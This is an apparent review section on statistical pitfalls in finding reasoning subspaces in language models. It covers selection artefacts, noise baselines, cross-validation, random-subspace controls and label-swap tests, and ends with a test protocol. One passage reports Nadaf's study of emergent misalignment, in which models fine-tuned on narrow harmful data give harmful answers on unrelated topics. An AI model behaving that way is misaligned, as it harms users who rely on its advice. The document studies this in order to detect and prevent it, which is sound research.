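In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) choose directions by their effect on what the model might say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. Averaging should reduce effects specific to one sentence and leave those that make the model ready to express a concept. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

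The J-space contains what the model is about to write and, according to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, also intermediate reasoning steps that the model uses without putting them into words. For example, to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the model has to identify France, although the answer does not mention it. Anthropic, which developed the method and applied it to its model Claude, reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use the same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

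When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar, recalled simple facts and interacted normally, but it lost what the company calls "higher-order cognitive functions". Silent inferences that pass through an intermediate concept therefore appear to need the J-space. The J-space affects performance on these tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations, which is further evidence that the size of an activation is a poor guide to its role.

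These findings concern necessity and selectivity, which contrastive selection alone cannot test. The method also avoids one of the problems that Ma and colleagues found, because it does not compare reasoning text with other text. But it selects representations for their influence on output, so removing them should have some effect. The strength of the result depends on how that effect compares with the effect of removing other directions that influence the output equally.

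The J-space is also broader than a reasoning subspace, since it includes concepts that the model can report or keep active without using them to reason. Finding "France" in the J-space doesn't show where the model performs the inference. Earlier layers could identify the country and write the result to the J-space, and later layers could read it from there to find the currency.

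## When the selection procedure creates the subspace

All the methods described so far involve choosing which texts to compare, which directions to try, which layer to report and how to score the result. Sometimes the evidence for a reasoning subspace comes mostly from these choices rather than from the model.

Let S be the whole procedure used to find a published subspace, including the data, labels, search and score. The subspace is a *selection artefact* with respect to a claim if S would give about the same score when the claim is false. For example, if the claim is that a subspace encodes a model's assessment of validity, S should give a much lower score on a model that never computes validity, or on labels unrelated to validity.

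Whether a subspace is an artefact depends on what someone claims it represents. The last-layer subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found in Qwen carries the labels 1 and 2, so it would be an artefact only if someone presented it as a subspace for logic.

Artefacts have four main sources. The cases below show where each problem can arise, though not all of them turned out to be artefacts.

| Source | Case |
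|---|---|
| Searching many candidates | Kean and Boix-Adsera highlight one layer out of 15 in each model, where the subspace looked specific to logic |
| A contrast that differs in more than reasoning | Ma and colleagues activated many supposed reasoning features by inserting a few words into web text |
| A score that a subspace can earn without reasoning | Random directions scored about 99 per cent on Yuan and Su's patching test |
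| A search flexible enough to succeed on anything | Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps matched a program to networks with random weights |

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For instance, testing a subspace on new examples corrects for a search that succeeded by chance, but not for a contrast between mathematics and trivia, because the new examples repeat that contrast.

### Twenty coordinates of pure noise

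Suppose an experimenter has activations for 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, all independent noise unrelated to validity. She ranks the coordinates by how strongly they correlate with the label.

The correlation between one noise coordinate and the label averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√199, or about 0.071. Among 4,096 draws from a bell curve, the most extreme is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero. The largest chance correlation is therefore about 3.8 × 0.071 = 0.27.

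The 20 most extreme draws are about 3.1 standard deviations from zero on average, which gives a correlation of r = 0.22. The experimenter flips the sign of every coordinate with a negative correlation and adds the 20 together. If each coordinate has a variance of one, it now averages +r on valid arguments and −r on invalid ones, so the sum averages +4.4 and −4.4. Within each class, the sum has a standard deviation of √20 · √(1 − r²), which is also about 4.4. Each class average is therefore one standard deviation from the midpoint, and 84 per cent of a bell curve lies on the correct side of a boundary at that distance. For k coordinates with an average correlation of r,

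accuracy on the same examples ≈ Φ(√k · r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

On new arguments, the chosen coordinates average zero in both classes, so the sum is no better than a coin toss.

| Noise coordinates chosen | Accuracy on the same 200 examples (%) | Accuracy on new examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 50 |
| 5 | 71 | 50 |
| 20 | 84 | 50 |
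| 100 | 97 | 50 |

More data reduces the problem. With 2,000 examples, the best 20 noise coordinates would reach only about 62 per cent accuracy on the examples used to choose them. More candidates make it worse, and dictionaries can be much larger than the residual stream. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) picked 300 SAE features related to refusing harmful requests from dictionaries with up to 131,072 entries. If all 131,072 entries were Gaussian noise, the best 20 would reach about 91 per cent accuracy on the 200 examples used to choose them.

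Khan and colleagues added a second filter, which kept only features whose directions changed the model's output. This filter may not be very strict, since all 300 features passed it in Llama-3.1-8B. They see this as a sign that the larger dictionary contains more directions relevant to refusal, but a low threshold could also explain it.

### Repeating the selection inside each fold

Cross-validation is a common way to test a probe on examples it was not fitted to. The experimenter divides the data into parts called folds. With ten folds, for example, she fits the probe on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set.

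Cross-validation does not help if she chose the coordinates before dividing the data. In the noise example, it would still give about 84 per cent, because every test example had already influenced which 20 coordinates she kept. If she instead chooses the coordinates again in every round, using only the nine training parts, the result falls to 50 per cent on average.

The same applies to the layer and the rank. Suppose that removing a subspace lowers accuracy on a control task by 5 points at each of 15 layers, and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points. The most favourable measurement is on average 1.7 standard errors, or about 5 points, better than the truth, so the drop at that layer would appear to be about zero. An experimenter who highlighted that layer would report perfect selectivity for a subspace that affects both tasks. In practice, the layers are tested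 on the same questions, so their errors tend to be similar and the bias is smaller.

Nested cross-validation treats the choice of coordinates, layer, rank and regularisation as part of the fitting. In each round, the experimenter sets aside one part of the data and makes these choices using the rest, which she splits again to compare the options. She then tests the finished probe on the part she set aside. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than one particular subspace.

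Interventions are often too slow to repeat this many times. A faster alternative is to make all the choices on a development set, as Fang, Thai and Lei did for the layer and steering strength, and then evaluate once on a separate test set.

Related examples must also stay in the same split. If arguments from the same template appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by recognising the template. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation, and put all examples of a behaviour in a given setting into the same split. None of the texts in their 9,353 test pairs appears in the training or validation data.

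### What beating a random subspace shows

Experimenters often repeat an intervention with a random subspace of the same rank. In a d-dimensional residual stream, a random subspace of rank k contains on average only k/d of the squared activation, which is 0.24 per cent for ten directions out of 4,096. If the candidate subspace contains 20 per cent, removing it takes away about 80 times as much squared activation as removing the random one. The greater damage may then show only that the candidate contains more of the model's activation.

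*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) states this limit clearly for a subspace related to behaviour rather than reasoning. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf identified a "persona" subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers and removed it throughout such training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent, whereas removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 per cent.

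The random subspace matched the candidate in rank, layers and type of intervention, but not in its share of the activation. Four random directions contain about 4/5,120 of it, or 0.08 per cent, whereas the persona subspace contains a much larger share. Nadaf concludes that the comparison cannot distinguish "this direction in particular" from "a direction the model measurably uses". A *usage-matched* control, a random subspace with the same share of the activation as the candidate, could separate the two, but Nadaf did not run one. The experiment also used only one random subspace. Its three repetitions varied the training run, so they don't show how much the effect differs between random subspaces.

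In a second experiment, adding the main persona direction to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 per cent of cases, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none. Vector length therefore cannot explain the difference. But a random vector points mostly along directions that the model hardly uses, so this experiment also lacks a usage-matched comparison.

A control can match the activations more closely if it reuses their pattern of variation. Gao and colleagues subtract the average from each training activation, multiply each difference by a random number from a normal distribution, and add the products. The resulting vectors tend to point along the directions in which the activations vary most.

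Drawing random control subspaces from a model's activations can fail when a few coordinates dominate. In Qwen3-8B, a single outlier coordinate dominates most layers, so nearly every control would point along it. The experimenter could exclude such outliers, draw many random subspaces from the remaining activations, and keep those whose share of the activation matches that of the candidate subspace.

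How close an SAE feature's direction is to others in the dictionary may also affect steering results. In several models, Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbors needed less steering to increase refusals. The strongest rank correlation between this crowding and the required steering strength was −0.546. Some of the difference between a candidate feature and random ones may therefore come from how crowded their surroundings are.

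### Three random controls for one direction

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of random direction in one experiment. The experiment added a difference-of-means direction, intended to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes, at layer 28 and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 test items.

Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions of each kind. Because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, they scaled every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.09 to 0.11. They chose the scales without looking at the results on the test items.

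*Isotropic* directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the d-dimensional space, so they preserve only the scale of the intervention. *PCA-restricted* directions are random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most.

*Sign-randomised* directions preserve the most. The original direction is the average of the differences d₁, …, dₙ between the positive and negative members of each pair. For the control, a coin toss decides whether to reverse each difference:

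v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ)/n, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

This preserves the pairs, the geometry of their activations and the formula, while breaking the consistent link with the label.

The real direction had an average effect of 4.23. The table compares it with the controls, using an adjusted p-value below 0.01 as the threshold.

| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the real direction | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
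|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| PCA-restricted | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The direction clearly beats the isotropic controls, but its advantage shrinks as the controls preserve more of the activations' structure. It narrowly fails the comparison with sign-randomised directions.

That failure is hard to interpret because many sign-randomised directions resemble the real one. About a quarter have a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it have cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. In the extreme case where every pair differed by the same vector, any combination of signs would give a multiple of that vector, so the rescaled sign-randomised direction would be the original or its negative, unless the signs cancelled exactly.

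More generally, let u be the real direction, scaled to length one. The part of v along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢᵀu)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square. The length of v is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical size of the cosine:

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The √n cancels, so adding more pairs does not solve the problem. In this experiment A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer, all using related Qwen models, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

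The p-value can still be valid when the controls resemble the candidate, because its calculation relies on the two members of a pair being interchangeable if the claim were false. But the comparison has little power to distinguish the candidate from its close neighbours. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines, which requires only the stored activations.

They also related each direction's effect to its cosine with the real direction.

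| Average cosine with the real direction | Share of the real direction's effect (%) |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80 |
| 0.00 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 73 |
| 0.49 | 85 |
| 0.90 | 97 |

Reversing the real direction changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, so the effect depends on direction. But a direction with a cosine of only 0.3 with the real one produced nearly three quarters of the effect, so a strong effect does not identify one direction precisely. These figures come from one behaviour, model and layer, and the three kinds of control differ in more than their cosines.

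Luo and colleagues also required the direction to help fairly consistently across test items. It failed this test against all three controls because the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5. They had not established how sensitive the test is, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence. They did show that a direction can pass the whole set of tests. One meant to make models continue English text in French passed in two models, but that result did not hold up in a sensitivity analysis that slightly relaxed the assumptions about randomisation.

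In a further test, Luo and colleagues wrote prompts about 64 facts, with the user either right or wrong about each. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right. The direction may therefore have raised scores by making the model more likely to disagree with the user, regardless of whether the user was right.

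### Changing the answer labels

Many reasoning experiments use multiple-choice answers, so a direction can change the score by making one label more likely. Gao and colleagues tested this with steering directions built from NormBank, where A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then changed what the letters meant while keeping the directions fixed.

Suppose a direction is meant to shift answers from taboo to expected, where A originally labels the taboo answer and C the expected one. After the two labels are swapped, the direction should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

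Each result is the change in the difference between two answers' log-likelihoods, minus the effect of random vectors, averaged over four models and three pairs of labels.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
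| expected, normal, taboo (reversed) | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original labels, the two explanations predict the same result. In all five other arrangements, the directions favoured the original letter more than the intended meaning. Reversing the labels eliminated the average shift towards the intended meaning.

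Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with the words themselves or with invented codewords, such as "wug" for "expected". To compare these formats, they divided each effect by its standard deviation across test pairs. The standardized effect was 4.94 for the original letters, 5.49 for the words and 4.71 for the codewords, but about zero when the letters were reversed.

A plausible explanation is that the directions contain information about both the letter and the meaning. These favour opposite answers when the labels are reversed, but codewords remove the conflict because there is no old letter to favour. However, the standardised figures measure how consistent an effect is, so they do not show that the codeword effect is as large as the original.

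A direction built from the labels alone, without any social situation, raised the score by 2.618 when the answers were words and by only 0.114 to 0.277 in the other formats. Recognising the word "expected" may therefore be enough to produce the effect for word answers, but it doesn't easily explain the result for codewords.

Even steering along a direction that follows meaning may not improve a model's judgement. Gao and colleagues compared pairs in which the same behaviour was more acceptable in one context than in the other. Steering along their directions reduced the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by 0.17 to 1.48 points compared with steering along random vectors, depending on the answer format. The directions shifted answers towards a label without helping the models decide when it applied. A supposed validity direction could likewise make a model call more arguments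 valid without making it better at logic.

The letter effect came mainly from a small part of each direction. Gao and colleagues identified the subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that most affected the choice between A, B and C. This subspace contained 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The rest of the direction produced 1.0 per cent. The letter effect almost disappeared when they built the direction from activations at the end of the situation, before the model had read the answer options.

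The pattern varied between models and tasks. In a larger test that also changed the set of symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than the original symbol, while the other three models followed the original symbol more. The models split the same way on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and is closer to reasoning. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the average effect followed meaning more than the original letter in all five rearrangements.

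Changing the contrast can reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues averaged the directions from all six arrangements of the letters. On average, the resulting directions followed meaning more than they followed the original symbol, although one model still slightly favoured the symbol. The effect with the original letters fell from 4.624 to 1.255, so a direction built with fixed labels can look much stronger than one built with balanced labels.

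### Finding the same subspace again

If a subspace reflects something about the model, a repeated search should usually find a similar one. Let U and V be the subspaces from two searches, each with k perpendicular columns of length one. Their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖²/k

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in UᵀV (the squared Frobenius norm). The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Rotating the columns within either subspace does not affect it.

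For random subspaces, the expected fraction of each column of V's squared length that lies in U is k/d. Summing over the k columns gives k²/d, and dividing by k gives a chance value of k/d. For rank k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 0.0024.

Repeating the search with a new random seed but the same data tests only whether the optimisation gives consistent results. In the noise example, the experimenter would choose the same 20 coordinates every time she ranked them using the same 200 examples. If she used 200 new examples, the new set of coordinates would share only about 0.1 coordinates with the old set on average (20 × 20/4,096).

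The chance value k/d is also easy to exceed. Suppose all activity lies within 50 directions, and a method picks ten of them at random. The expected overlap between two runs would be 10/50 = 0.2, more than 80 times the chance value for the full stream, though neither subspace has anything to do with reasoning. A better baseline is the overlap that the same procedure produces with shuffled labels.

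In an example from Nadaf with real activations, persona subspaces from four different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the chance value of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Another comparison measured how similarly three separately trained models had changed. The theoretical chance level was 0.014, but randomly generated model changes with nothing in common scored 0.11 after the same processing, about eight times that level. The real models scored 0.90, well above both.

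A subspace can be stable across datasets and still be confounded. If every dataset contrasts mathematics with trivia, every search may find the same direction for mathematical vocabulary. Finding it again confirms that the contrast produces this direction, but is not evidence that the direction represents reasoning. Testing that requires changing the contrast between searches, for example by using reasoning problems without mathematical vocabulary.

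A subspace can be real even if different searches find different versions of it. Suppose a model writes its verdict along one direction and a copy along a perpendicular one. One search may find the first direction and another the second. The two have zero overlap, yet retaining either should work. If the two directions instead result from overfitting, neither should work well on new examples.

Overlap can also be low because part of each subspace has no effect. If a search adds arbitrary directions that no later layer reads, those directions will differ between runs even when the useful part is identical. Comparing the subspaces' effects as well as their geometry can reveal this.

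### A test design for a new claim

Suppose someone wants to claim that a rank-2 subspace at a middle layer carries a model's classification of validity. The steps below are ordered to keep the choices separate from the evidence for them, and they draw partly on the protocol of Luo and colleagues.

1. **State the claim.** Say whether the subspace should be decodable, sufficient, necessary, selective or causally faithful, and what result would count against it. "Carries validity" could mean any of these.

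2. **Balance and divide the data.** Give valid and invalid arguments the same vocabulary, length and number of negations, and vary which label means valid. Divide the data into sets for building, choosing and testing, and keep each template in only one set.

3. **Choose and freeze.** Run the search on the building set and use the second set to choose the layer, rank and strength of any intervention. Record how many combinations were tried. Save the subspace before running the model on the test set, and do not adjust it afterwards.

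4. **Run the search where it should fail.** Repeat it with arbitrary labels assigned to templates, as in a control task, and on an untrained copy of the model. If it scores about as well, the search is too flexible to support the claim.

5. **Intervene on the test set.** Use retention for sufficiency, ablation for necessity and interchange interventions for causal faithfulness. Compare the result with isotropic and usage-matched subspaces, and with subspaces from the same procedure after randomising the labels. Draw many of each. With three comparisons and a p-value threshold of 0.01, the standard correction for multiple tests requires about 300 draws of each kind.

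6. **Check that the test can detect an effect.** Apply it to a case with a known answer, such as a small network built to compute a known intermediate value. Without this check, a negative result may only mean that the test is too weak.

7. **Change the answers.** Reverse the labels, then replace them with codewords, while keeping the subspace fixed. First confirm that the unaltered model understands the new labels. Swapping the subspace between a valid and an invalid argument should transfer the verdict, whichever symbol now expresses it.

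8. **Repeat the search.** Use new seeds, new examples and a different contrast. Report the overlap next to the value obtained with shuffled labels, and check whether each subspace works on the other's test data.

9. **Move to held-out tasks.** Test the frozen subspace on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps. Include some that require the same inference in another form, and others that require a different judgement but have answers of the same length and format. For example, removing the subspace should impair judgements about whether a conclusion follows from rules written as code. It should not impair judgements about whether a factual statement is true, even when both tasks use the labels 1 and 2.
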